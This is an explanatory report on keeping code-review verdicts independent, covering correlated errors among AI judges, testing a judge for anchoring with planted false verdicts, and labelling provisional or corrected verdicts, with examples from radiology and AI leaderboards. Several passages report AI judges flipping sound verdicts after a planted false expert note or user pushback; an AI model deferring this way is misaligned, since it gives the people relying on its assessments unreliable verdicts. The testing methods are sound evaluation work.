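Agreement between two reviewers is worth most when the second did not rely on the first. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time, on sound and faulty changes alike, and a change is equally likely to be either. One "accept" gives odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4:1, that the change is sound. If two judges accept it and their errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply:

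4 × 4 = 16, or odds of 16:1

Now suppose the second judge copies the first half the time and otherwise judges independently. Both accept a sound change with probability

0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72

and a faulty one with probability

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

The odds are 0.72 to 0.12, or only 6:1. Most of the loss comes from the first small amount of copying.

| Share of cases in which the second judge copies | Odds after both accept | Chance that the change is sound |
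|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16:1 | 94% |
| 25% | 8.5:1 | 89% |
| 50% | 6:1 | 86% |
| 75% | 4.75:1 | 83% |
| 100% | 4:1 | 80% |

Copying also hides mistakes. Independent judges disagree on 32% of changes and are both wrong on 4%. When the second judge copies the first's verdict half the time, they disagree on only 16% and are both wrong on 12%. The company sees fewer disputes, but three times as many errors pass both reviews.

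Judges that never see each other's verdicts can still make the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked a model the same question several times and took the majority verdict. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the errors of repeated votes correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

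Their statistical model gives each case its own probability q that a vote will be right. Across cases, q follows a beta distribution with

α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1)

where p is the accuracy of a single vote and ρ is the correlation between errors. When ρ is high, q is usually close to 0 or 1, so the votes tend to be right or wrong together. For a judge that is 80% accurate, a majority of three independent votes would be right 89.6% of the time. With ρ at 0.7, the model gives 80.5%, so the two extra votes add almost nothing.

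Mixing different models did not make their errors independent either, since mixed juries also did worse than independent errors would predict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, likewise found that the same prompts misled both ordinary language models used as judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and judges that were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text.

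Giving the judges different evidence is probably more useful than adding votes. Two models that only read the retry code may both overlook what happens when the bank's reply is lost. If one of them runs the code against a simulated bank that loses replies, it can catch the fault.

In the protocol above, the company should combine the first verdict with the view the second reviewer recorded at step 4. Her verdict at step 5 already reflects the first one, so combining those two would count the first reviewer's opinion twice. Dror describes the same error in court, where jurors hear an eyewitness and then a DNA expert whose conclusion was influenced by that eyewitness. To learn how reliable independent agreement is, the company can look at past changes that two reviewers accepted independently and count how many later proved faulty.

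### Which verdicts to reopen

No company can review everything twice. Whether a second review is worthwhile depends on how likely the verdict is to be wrong and on what a mistake would cost:

value = pcL − (1 − p)kM − R

Here p is the chance that the verdict is wrong. As before, c is the chance that the review corrects a wrong verdict, and k is the chance that it changes a right one to a wrong one. L is the loss avoided by a correction, M is the loss from a needless reversal, and R is the resources the review uses.

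Suppose a review takes one hour, corrects half of all wrong verdicts and spoils 5% of right ones, and a needless reversal costs four hours. If the retry code has a 4% chance of a fault that would take 100 hours to clean up, reviewing it again is worth

0.04 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.96 × 0.05 × 4 − 1 ≈ 0.8 hours

A change to the wording of an error message might have a 40% chance of being wrong but take only two hours to fix later. Reopening that verdict has a value of about −0.7 hours, so the company should leave it alone. A narrow margin alone may not justify reopening a verdict, but high stakes can, even when the verdict is fairly safe.

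Among verdicts with similar stakes, the second reviewer should see the close ones first. Lukassen and colleagues found that most kinds of irrelevant cue mainly reversed verdicts that the typed decision models had been unsure of. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) note in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* that bias is also more likely to affect people's decisions when the evidence is ambiguous, and they cite a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Disagreement between judges is another useful sign, as it was in *Jagged Judges*.

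But a confident verdict can also be wrong. Rewriting the better of two answers in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%, so it probably reversed many verdicts that had not been close. The retry code looked tidy and passed its tests, so the decision to accept it might not have looked close either. The company should therefore keep part of its review budget for a random sample of verdicts, whatever their margins.

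New facts can justify reopening a verdict, however clear-cut it was. If a bank announces that its replies sometimes fail to arrive after a successful charge, every accepted change that retries a payment needs another review. Those changes are easy to find if reviewers recorded the evidence behind each verdict.

### When to show the earlier verdict

The worksheet rates another examiner's decision as completely irrelevant because the second examiner has the same material and can judge it herself. In software, the second reviewer doesn't always have the same material. The first reviewer may have watched a failure on a server that no longer exists, or spoken to an engineer at the bank who has since left. If she wrote down what she saw or heard, the second reviewer should get those notes as evidence at step 4, without the verdict.

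Sometimes the verdict is the only record of what the first reviewer knew. For example, a payments specialist with 20 years' experience may have returned the code with the comment "this will go wrong at month end" and then left the company. Hiding her verdict would discard evidence. The second reviewer should still record their own view first, then read the comment and weigh it by how often the specialist was right.

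Dror advises weighing how relevant information is against how strongly it biases. Information that is very relevant and only slightly biasing should be available, while information that is barely relevant but strongly biasing may not be worth the risk. A warning that running the tests will charge real cards is the first kind, and the reviewer needs to see it before she starts. An anonymous "accept" with no reasons is the second kind.

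There may also be no time for a fresh review. If customers are paying twice right now, the engineer on duty should see every earlier finding and verdict immediately. She can switch the change off and leave the independent review until the duplicate charges have stopped.

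## Testing an evaluation pipeline for anchoring

An earlier verdict's effect on a judge varies with the model, the task and the wording, so a company can't learn from published experiments how large the effect is for its own judge. The payment company can measure it on a few hundred archived code changes whose later history it knows. It has to find out how often the judge changes its verdict for no reason, then vary only what the judge sees of earlier verdicts.

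### Measuring the noise floor

Running the judge several times on identical input measures the noise floor. Setting the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero reduces the noise but often doesn't remove it. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two chatbot answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times each, at temperature zero. On average, two runs on the same prompt disagreed 6.4% of the time. The verdict never changed for 40 of the prompts, but about a third of the pairs of runs disagreed for the other ten.

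In a larger test of 5,000 comparisons, the same judge's rate was 4.9%. Across four judges and two benchmarks, the rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a company can't rely on a rate measured for another judge.

Recent models also differ in how consistently they grade. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two judges each graded 52 AI-written research papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the papers the same overall grade every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. These figures are not comparable with Ayyagari's, because requiring four grades to match is a stricter test than requiring two verdicts to match.

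*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examines how many repetitions a stable verdict needs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at the default temperature. Yagubyan drew smaller samples of those verdicts and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 repetitions on average, but only three on the 14 most stable questions and more than 50 on the rest.

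Eleven is therefore not a general rule, especially as the study used older models and closely matched answers. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so the order probably caused some of the changes. It is better to keep the order fixed when measuring the noise floor and to test order effects separately, as *Jagged Judges* does.

A stable majority can still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, found that each judge's scores were consistent but biased in a direction specific to that judge. More repetitions made the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

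The payment company could start with five runs per case and add more where the verdicts differ between runs. It should record the share of runs that give each verdict as well as the majority verdict. If an old "return" verdict lowers the share of "accept" verdicts from 95% to 60%, the majority is still "accept", but a live pipeline that calls the judge once will now return the code 40% of the time.

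### Five versions of each case

The company then gives the judge each archived change in five versions, each in a new conversation.

| Version | What the judge sees before its final verdict |
|---|---|
| All at once | The code and test results together |
| Staged, verdict visible | The code, its own first verdict, then the test results |
| Staged, verdict hidden | The code, a neutral placeholder, then the test results |
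| Planted label | The same as the visible version, but with a randomly chosen "accept" or "return" as the earlier verdict |
| Irrelevant label | The same layout, with a meaningless label such as "batch blue" |

Both staged versions should come from the same first exchange, so they differ only in whether they include the verdict. The placeholder has to replace the judge's reasons too, since reasons for accepting a change reveal the verdict.

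Suppose the judge accepts a group of changes after seeing only the code, and the tests then fail. Its average estimate of the chance of a fault is 60% when it sees all the evidence at once, 55% when the evidence arrives in stages with its first verdict hidden, and 40% when the evidence arrives in stages with that verdict visible. The full 20-point gap is anchoring in the sense that the peer-review trial tested. Receiving the evidence in stages accounts for 5 points and seeing the first verdict accounts for 15, so hiding old verdicts would remove only those 15 points. If staging had caused most of the gap, the remedy would be to give the judge all the evidence at once in a new conversation.

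A judge's first verdict usually matches the one it would give anyway, so there are few cases where anchoring could show. The planted label creates more disagreements, and because it is random, it carries no information about the code. The irrelevant label shows how much of any change comes from the extra line in the prompt, a control that Kapetanovic and colleagues said their experiment still needed. Comparing planted "accept" with planted "return" isolates the label's effect even better, because the two prompts differ by one word.

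*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test to this one. Four judges, able to run code and inspect the results, assessed agents' work on coding, database, file and web-search tasks. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts, then repeated the evaluation with a false note that a domain expert had already reached the opposite conclusion. In the worst combination of judge and dataset, the note overturned about 40% of the initially correct verdicts.

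A note that said "definitely" had more effect than one that said "might", and an expert's opinion had more effect than an earlier AI judge's. A note in the middle of the agent's record had roughly half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. The payment company should therefore plant its labels with the wording and position that its pipeline uses. It should also report results for false reports of failure and false reports of success separately, since the former did more damage on four of the five datasets.

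Some of those overturned verdicts may have been noise. If a judge gets a case right 70% of the time, the majority of three runs will be right 78% of the time, so a second set of three will be wrong 22% of the time even without the note. Running a second set without the note would show how many reversals to subtract as noise.

Throughout *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) subtracted the rate at which answers changed without pushback from the rate with it. They replayed each conversation with and without a single line of pushback, keeping the rest identical. In some arithmetic tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers without any pushback, so counting every changed answer would have overstated the pushback's effect.

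### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the planted label | Share of verdicts that match the label when the judge sees it, minus the share that match the same label when it doesn't |
| Corrections blocked | Among wrong first verdicts, the share the judge corrects with the verdict hidden, minus the share it corrects with the verdict visible |
| Errors induced | Among cases the judge gets right with no label, the share that switch to a planted wrong label, minus the share that switch to it on plain repetition |
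| Distance from the all-at-once verdict | The gap between the staged and all-at-once estimates, with a sign showing its direction |
| Acceptance decisions changed | Cases accepted in one version and returned in the other, counted separately in each direction |

For the fourth measure, let p₁ be the first estimate, p_all the all-at-once estimate and p_staged the final staged one. Then

distance = (p_all − p_staged) × sign(p_all − p₁)

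where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If the first estimate is 10% and the all-at-once estimate is 40%, a staged estimate of 30% gives a distance of +10 points, which is anchoring. A staged estimate of 50% gives −10, which is over-correction. The company should use half of its all-at-once runs to set the sign and the other half to measure the gap. Otherwise an estimate that is high by chance affects both factors and creates anchoring where there is none.

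The acceptance rate alone can hide changed decisions. If 12 changes move from "accept" to "return" and 12 others move from "return" to "accept", the rate stays the same although 24 decisions have changed. The Martingale Score can flag predictable revisions without any of these comparisons, but it can't show whether a visible verdict caused the revisions.

Some of the planted labels must be right, because a judge that ignores every earlier verdict will do well on a test with only wrong labels, even if it throws away useful information. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) illustrates this problem in judges that could consult both a record and the documents. Presenting the record as less reliable or incomplete helped three of the four judges catch errors they had missed, but their false alarms returned to about the same level as without the record. They seem to have switched from trusting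 the record to trusting the documents, instead of weighing the two case by case.

Before it sees any results, the company should decide how large an effect would make it change the pipeline. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) set its threshold for a serious failure in advance, at 20%. AI judges in simulated court cases adopted a planted error in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. Three of the eight models produced 81 of the 111 failures, so an average over several models can make the worst ones look safe. A payment company would probably want a much lower threshold than 20%.

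### How many cases the test needs

Kapetanovic and colleagues' wrong-label experiment offers a realistic target, because agreement with the planted label rose from about 11% to just under 19%. Suppose the payment company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11% to 18%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If separate sets of cases go into the two arms, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.11 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.18 − 0.11)² ≈ 393

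The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The company needs about 390 cases per arm, or 780 in all.

Giving the same cases to both arms usually requires fewer, because only the cases whose verdict changes carry information about the difference. Let b be the share of cases that move to the planted label when the judge sees it, and c the share that move away from it. The number of cases is then roughly

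n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

| Move to the label | Move away from it | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0% | about 110 |
| 10% | 3% | about 210 |
| 16% | 9% | about 400 |

The net rise is seven points in every row. The last row describes a judge so noisy that its two verdicts on a case are practically unrelated. In that row, pairing still halves the number of cases the company has to find, but it doesn't reduce the number of verdicts, because the judge assesses each of the 400 cases twice. With 219 paired cases, Kapetanovic and colleagues got a 95% interval of 3.7 to 11.4 points for the rise. Two separate groups of 219 with the same rates would have given an interval of roughly 0.6 to 14 points.

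These counts cover only cases with a wrong label. If the company assigns "accept" and "return" at random, about half the labels will be right, so it needs twice as many cases.

Repeated calls cannot make up for a shortage of cases. With n cases and m repeated comparisons on each, the variance of the average effect is approximately

s²/n + e²/(nm)

where s is how much the true effect differs from case to case and e is the noise in one comparison. Repetition shrinks only the second term. Suppose s is 30 percentage points and e is 40. Spending 2,000 comparisons on 20 cases gives a margin of error of about 13 points either way, while spending them on 400 cases gives about 3. The first design measures those 20 cases very precisely and says little about the next one.

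Ayyagari found the same limit in rankings of ten models. On a benchmark of 500 prompts, five to seven of the nine pairs of neighbouring models would have been too close to separate even with a perfectly consistent judge.

A small test that finds no effect is weak evidence that none exists. If none of 24 cases changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. Huang and Zhang call an effect "unresolved" when its interval includes zero, and the payment company would do well to use the same word in its results.

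### How the test can mislead

The most basic mistake is letting the agent revise its code between rounds, so the company has to freeze each change before the test starts.

Scores near either end of a scale leave little room for an effect. On one of Ayyagari's benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave answers an average score of 9.58 out of 10, so a planted high score could hardly have raised them. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), one grader's scores changed only slightly when researchers flipped the evidence given to AI scientists, because it gave most of the AI scientists' work a zero on every version.

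Testing on easy cases makes a judge look more independent than it is. Huang and Zhang asked models whether actions in short stories were wrong, then had a user state the opposite view fairly confidently. The effect of the user's view was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own answers had been divided than on those where they had all agreed. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that decisions recorded for another request's past cases shifted approval by 11.5 points on borderline requests and 4 points on the others.

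But a test that uses only borderline cases exaggerates the problem. The company should sample cases in the proportions it meets in practice and report the borderline ones separately. If 10% of changes are borderline and move by 45 points, while the other 90% move by 5, the overall effect is 9 points, and each group accounts for half of it. The company should use separate runs to sort the cases and to measure the effect, or the same random variation will influence both.

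A provider may update or withdraw the judge during the test. Ayyagari planned to compare two Gemini Pro models, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study. If the payment company ran the hidden version in March and the visible one in April, an update to the judge between the two runs could be mistaken for anchoring. Running all five versions in mixed order prevents this, and repeating a fixed set of cases at the end will reveal many changes in the judge.

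Software faults can also look like anchoring. In an experiment where judges debated over several rounds, Yang and colleagues kept the previous verdict whenever their program couldn't read a new one. They hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how often this happened. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of one judge's replies were unreadable, mostly because they reached the length limit before giving a verdict. The company should save every reply and count unreadable ones as missing.

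The judge may also have memorized the case during training. The simulated judges in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* were given the correct record, but they may have rejected the planted error because they had memorized the case. Using private code from the company's own archive reduces this risk.

### Testing human reviewers

People can't forget their first verdict on request, so the version of the test that hides it has to change for them. One group can read the code and record a verdict before seeing the test results, while another sees the same material in the same order without recording a first verdict. To test the influence of a colleague's verdict, the company can randomly show or hide a genuine one. This is the best place to start because it needs no false information.

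Each reviewer should see a given change only once, since she would recognise it the second time. The company needs enough reviewers as well as enough changes. If only four people judge 100 changes each, the results are good evidence about those four people but may not apply to other reviewers.

Planting false verdicts deceives reviewers, so it needs stricter rules. Telling reviewers exactly what is being tested would probably make them more careful than usual, but they can agree beforehand to occasional unannounced tests, as the fingerprint experts in the Madrid experiment did. The company must not penalize anyone who refuses. It should plant false verdicts only on archived changes, in a system that cannot release code, and should never attribute them to a real colleague. Soon after the test, it should tell reviewers what was false and let them withdraw their data.

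Managers should see only group results. A reviewer who expects a planted "accept" to count against her at her next appraisal has good reason to refuse to take part, and one reversal is weak evidence about her. An ethics board, or someone else outside the reviewers' chain of command, should approve the plan before testing starts.

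## Telling users that a verdict is provisional or has changed

People act on verdicts that reviewers still expect to revise. A release engineer who sees "accept" beside the retry code may send it to every customer, and another team may copy it into the refunds service. Changing the verdict to "return" later protects customers only if those people hear about it. The payment company should mark the first verdict to limit how people use it, and record who relied on it.

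### Writing the notice

A provisional notice should state the verdict's status, the evidence considered, what is still pending, when the verdict will be reviewed, what readers may do in the meantime, and who will be told if the verdict changes. Once the tests have passed, the company could issue this notice.

| Item | Notice of 1 June |
|---|---|
| Status | Provisional: accept |
| Evidence considered | The code and the full test suite, which passed. No test covers a bank that takes the money and then sends no reply. |
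| Still awaited | Logs of retries in which the bank had already taken the money |
| Review due | After 300 such retries or on 1 July, whichever comes first |
| Permitted meanwhile | Use for up to 1% of payments. Do not copy the code into other services. |
| Who will hear of a change | The payments team, customer support and everyone who has opened this notice |

The sentence about the missing test is probably the most useful one. An engineer can't tell from the word "provisional" what might go wrong, but anyone who knows the bank can raise the problem immediately once they know which test is missing. Stating the limit on use matters almost as much, because without it most readers will treat a provisional "accept" as an ordinary one.

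A week later, double charges appear in the logs. Under the company's rule, one confirmed case makes "return" final, so the second notice is no longer provisional.

| Item | Notice of 8 June |
|---|---|
| Status | Final: return. Replaces the provisional "accept" of 1 June, which was wrong. |
| What happened | The bank took seven payments but its replies were lost. The retry code then charged the customers again. |
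| Why the review missed it | None of the tests simulated a lost reply. |
| What to do now | Switch the change off. Remove any copies of the code. Refund the seven customers. |
| Still open | Whether other customers paid twice. The payments team will finish checking by 10 June. |
| Sent to | Everyone who received or opened the first notice |

### How often preliminary reports change

Radiologists have more experience with provisional verdicts than software companies do. At night, a trainee often reads an emergency scan and writes a preliminary report, which a senior radiologist checks hours later. Emergency doctors can't always wait for the second reading, so they sometimes treat patients or send them home based on the first.

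Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, studied what happened after trainees' reports were changed at a two-site emergency department in Toronto. They asked 40 emergency doctors to spend six months logging any changed report that made them call a patient back, alter treatment or worry about a significant effect. The doctors logged 28 cases among 18,185 images, or 0.15%. The trainee had missed something in 23 of them. The correction took a median of 4.8 hours, and 19 of the 28 patients (67.9%) had left before the emergency doctor heard about the correction. The doctors reached every patient by telephone and did not think any of the errors had altered a long-term outcome.

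Other studies report very different rates. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* (Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) compared the preliminary and final versions of 7,209 CT reports from a German hospital and its network, and found changes in 17% and clinically important changes in 6%, roughly 40 times the Toronto rate. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022) counted 759 recalls among 171,419 emergency patients at a large hospital in Seoul, or 0.4%.

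| Study | What counted | How the researchers found it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | A change that an emergency doctor considered significant | Doctors chose to log it | 0.15% of all images |
| Son and colleagues | A change that made the hospital contact a patient who had gone home | Hospital recall records | 0.4% of emergency patients |
| Storjohann and colleagues | A change that two senior radiologists considered clinically important | Comparison of both versions of every report | 6% of CT reports |

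Part of the gap comes from the mix of image types. X-rays made up two-thirds of the Toronto images but only three of the 28 logged cases. Among 4,888 CT scans, the doctors logged 23 cases, or 0.47%. That is three times the overall rate but still only about a thirteenth of the German rate.

Differences in counting methods probably explain much of the rest. Busy doctors forget to log cases, and Friedman and colleagues did not check the radiology system for unlogged ones. The German researchers examined every pair of reports, but data-protection rules prevented them from following up patients, so they counted changes that could have affected treatment without knowing whether those changes did. The Seoul figure leaves out patients who were still in the hospital when the correction arrived, and such patients made up a third of the Toronto cases.

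In the Seoul study, 41 (6.0%) of the 686 recalled patients whom the researchers could follow had a delayed operation or went into intensive care. This is a different measure from the German 6%, which is a share of all the reports.

The payment company faces the same choice of methods when it publishes how often its verdicts change. If it counts only the reversals that somebody complained about, it will report a much lower rate than if it compares every provisional verdict with the final one, which requires keeping both versions. Storjohann and colleagues had to exclude 255 reports because edits made before the morning check had overwritten the original text.

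### Labelling and notification

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, recommends that radiology departments label preliminary reports as preliminary and archive them, because doctors may have based decisions on them. The archived copy should name the person or office that received the report and give the date and time. If the final report differs significantly, the radiologist should inform the treating doctor in a way that reasonably ensures receipt, and record this in the final report.

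The College describes its guidance as educational, not as a legal standard of care, so this duty is a professional one unless a law or hospital rule adds to it. *Society for Cardiovascular Magnetic Resonance guidelines for reporting cardiovascular magnetic resonance examinations* (Hundley, Bluemke and colleagues, 2009) similarly recommends sending written notice of a discrepancy to all the treating or referring doctors, which matters when several people have acted on the first report.

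If a department sent urgent messages about every change, people would soon ignore them. Under guidance from RSNA, a North American society of radiologists, a change is significant if the care team had access to the preliminary interpretation and the difference may alter the patient's tests or treatment. By that standard, a reviewer who fixes a typing error in the notice about the retry code doesn't need to tell anyone, but one who changes the verdict from "accept" to "return" does.

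The hospital in Seoul also reports discrepancies differently depending on how serious they are. For a critical discrepancy, the senior radiologist telephones a liaison doctor and files a report that automatically sends a text message to the doctor on call. For a minor one, the radiologist only files the report. The hospital then telephones every affected patient. The payment company could phone the engineer on duty about double charges and put a corrected comment about code style in a daily summary.

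Speed probably matters, although the evidence is mixed. Recalled patients in Seoul had about 1.65 times the odds of needing hospital admission if the final report came more than nine hours after the preliminary one. The delay was not associated with the more serious outcomes, and this kind of study can't show that the delay caused the admissions.

Written rules alone are not enough. The Toronto hospital already required prompt, direct communication, but staff had not followed the policy in several of the logged cases. Friedman and colleagues also recommend that doctors prepare for a correction before the patient leaves, by warning that the hospital may call within 24 to 36 hours and checking the patient's contact details. The software equivalent is to record who is using a provisional verdict when they first open it, since finding them afterwards is harder.

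### Status codes

FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data, turns these labels into codes that software can process. HL7, the standards body that publishes FHIR, defines 11 codes in *Diagnostic Report Status*, part of its draft of FHIR version 6. These are the most relevant ones.

| Code | Meaning | In the payment review |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Verified early results are available, but not all results are final | "Accept" after the tests, with the logs still to come |
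| Modified | The content changed before the report was final | The reviewer raises the chance of a fault while still waiting for the logs |
| Final | The report is complete and an authorised person has verified it | "Return" after a confirmed double charge |
| Amended | The content changed in any way after the report was final | The reviewer adds the name of the bank to a final notice |
| Corrected | The content changed after the report was final, to fix an error | "Accept" becomes final after 300 clean retries, and a double charge then turns up |
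| Appended | Somebody added content to a final report and left the rest alone | A note that the code also slows refunds |
| Entered in error | The sender has withdrawn a record that should never have existed | A verdict filed against the wrong change |

In the general standard, "amended" covers every change to a final report, including corrections and additions. HL7's *Laboratory Report Workflow*, a draft guide for laboratories, reserves it for changes that don't affect the result or its interpretation, such as changes to a patient's personal details. A program that receives "amended" therefore can't determine whether the result has changed without the sender's definition of the term. The payment company should have a separate code for a changed verdict.

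It should also avoid using "entered in error" to remove an embarrassing verdict. The reviewer did accept the retry code, and engineers acted on her decision, so the record should keep the verdict and mark it as replaced by a later one. When the laboratory withdraws a report, HL7 recommends replacing the conclusion with a statement that the report has been withdrawn. The original should still go into an archive that investigators can consult, for the reason the radiologists give.

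The review's status also has to be recorded separately from its verdict. "Preliminary" describes how far the review has got, while "accept", "return" and "cannot yet be determined" are its possible results. If the company used one field for both, "pending" could mean that nobody had reviewed the code or that a reviewer had found the evidence insufficient.

### Why a correction may not be enough

People who receive a correction may still use the information it withdrew. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. For *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one explained that the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, even when they remembered the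 correction. The effect was weaker when the messages replaced the withdrawn cause with another, arson.

People can also keep believing a verdict on someone's ability after it is withdrawn. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, told people they had done well or badly at an unfamiliar task, then revealed that the experimenters had fixed the results in advance. Both the participants and observers still judged the participants' ability partly by the false results. Explaining how such impressions persist generally removed the error from participants' views of themselves. At the payment company, an engineer who has read that an agent's change was faulty may still distrust the agent after learning that the finding was wrong.

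Warnings partly reduce the continued influence of misinformation. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found in *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation in Memory* that a detailed explanation of the effect worked better than a general reminder that reports can be wrong. Adding an alternative explanation for the events reduced the effect further but did not eliminate it.

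Repeating the original claim can make a correction more effective, though some writers avoid doing so for fear of making the claim more familiar. *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation* (Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky, 2017) reports an experiment in which corrections that explicitly repeated the false information reduced its influence more than those that did not, presumably because readers could see what was being replaced.

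Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, misinformation still had a small influence after a correction, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the original claim. They worked less well after a delay, after repeated exposure to the claim, or when the original source was credible. The mistakes of a reviewer whom everyone trusts may therefore be the hardest to correct.

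The notice of 8 June follows from these results. It repeats the old verdict, states that it was wrong and gives the reader a replacement explanation. An engineer who read only "verdict updated to return" would still remember that all the tests had passed and might think the reviewer was being fussy. The notice should also come quickly, from the team that issued the first one. Most of this research used short written stories that had no consequences for the readers, so the company should check that its notices work. A week after a correction, it could ask a few recipients whether they would reuse the code and why.

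### Provisional verdicts about AI systems

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), before determining whether the model needed them. They protect the model's weights from theft and restrict help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could not rule out the need for these safeguards because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on key tests. A passage quoted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* called the step "a precautionary and provisional action".

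This announcement contained much of what a provisional notice needs. Anthropic said the question was still open, explained what it would do in the meantime, and promised further evaluation, after which it might remove or adjust the safeguards. It didn't give a date for a decision or say how users would hear about it. The precaution was reasonable because omitting safeguards that were needed could help someone build a weapon, while the main harm of applying them unnecessarily would be blocking some legitimate requests.

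In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was still substantially uncertain whether some of its models had crossed its thresholds. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that it was high. Longer studies, including a laboratory trial, had also left the answer unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. A provisional verdict on one model can therefore become obsolete before anyone settles it. The company now plans to publish risk reports every three to six months, so readers at least know roughly when to look for updates.

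Anthropic also publishes a dated list of its safety policy versions, many with the changes marked. One version, from May 2026, revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Such a revision can change a model's classification without any new evidence about the model, so readers need to know which version each verdict is based on.

Leaderboard operators have a different reason to call early scores provisional. Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers, lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised this arrangement. According to its abstract, as quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, a few companies could test several versions privately and withdraw scores, which biased the published results.

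Choosing the best of several noisy scores makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. If the site then collects an equal number of new votes on that version and combines them with the old ones, about 8 points of the excess remain. With nine times as many new votes as old ones, 1.5 points remain. Using only the new votes would remove the excess.

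Under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear at all, but the policy doesn't specify how many new votes are enough. It does list reasons for removal, such as a difference between the released model and the tested one. In an earlier reply to its critics, Arena argued that the selection bias disappears quickly.

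Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains some changes more fully than others. In May 2026, Arena warned readers that scores might shift slightly over the next month as it added older votes, and explained why. In July, it reported that Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards now reflected votes from 1 July onwards, but gave no reason. In October, it explained that its measure of how agents recover from failed commands had counted some correct tests as failures and had given no credit to agents that never failed. Arena changed the method and renamed the measure, which makes it harder to mistake an old score for a new one.

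The October notice is a good correction in most respects, because it identifies the error and describes the replacement. But someone who chose a model in September because of its old score will learn of the change only if they visit the page where the notice appears.

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, words its labels to show that a verdict can change. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Its status is then "Currently Rated Helpful". The other main statuses are "Currently Rated Not Helpful" and "Needs More Ratings". AI systems have also written notes since 2025, and MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X* reports that these notes must pass the same test.

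Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which AI accounts wrote 31,464.

| Measure | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed, as a share of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Displayed, as a share of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time to a first verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

Only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human ones had a verdict (the first row divided by the second). The median of six hours covers only those notes, so promising the writer of a new note a verdict by the evening would be misleading. The share of AI notes on display fell from 19.4% for those written in February to 14.4% for those written in March, which Purnell attributes mainly to the newer notes having had less time to collect ratings.

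"Needs More Ratings" covers both notes with too few raters and notes with plenty of raters but support from only one political side. More ratings of any kind may help the first group, but the second needs approval from people who usually disagree with the notes' supporters. A better label would name the missing evidence, as the payment notice does.

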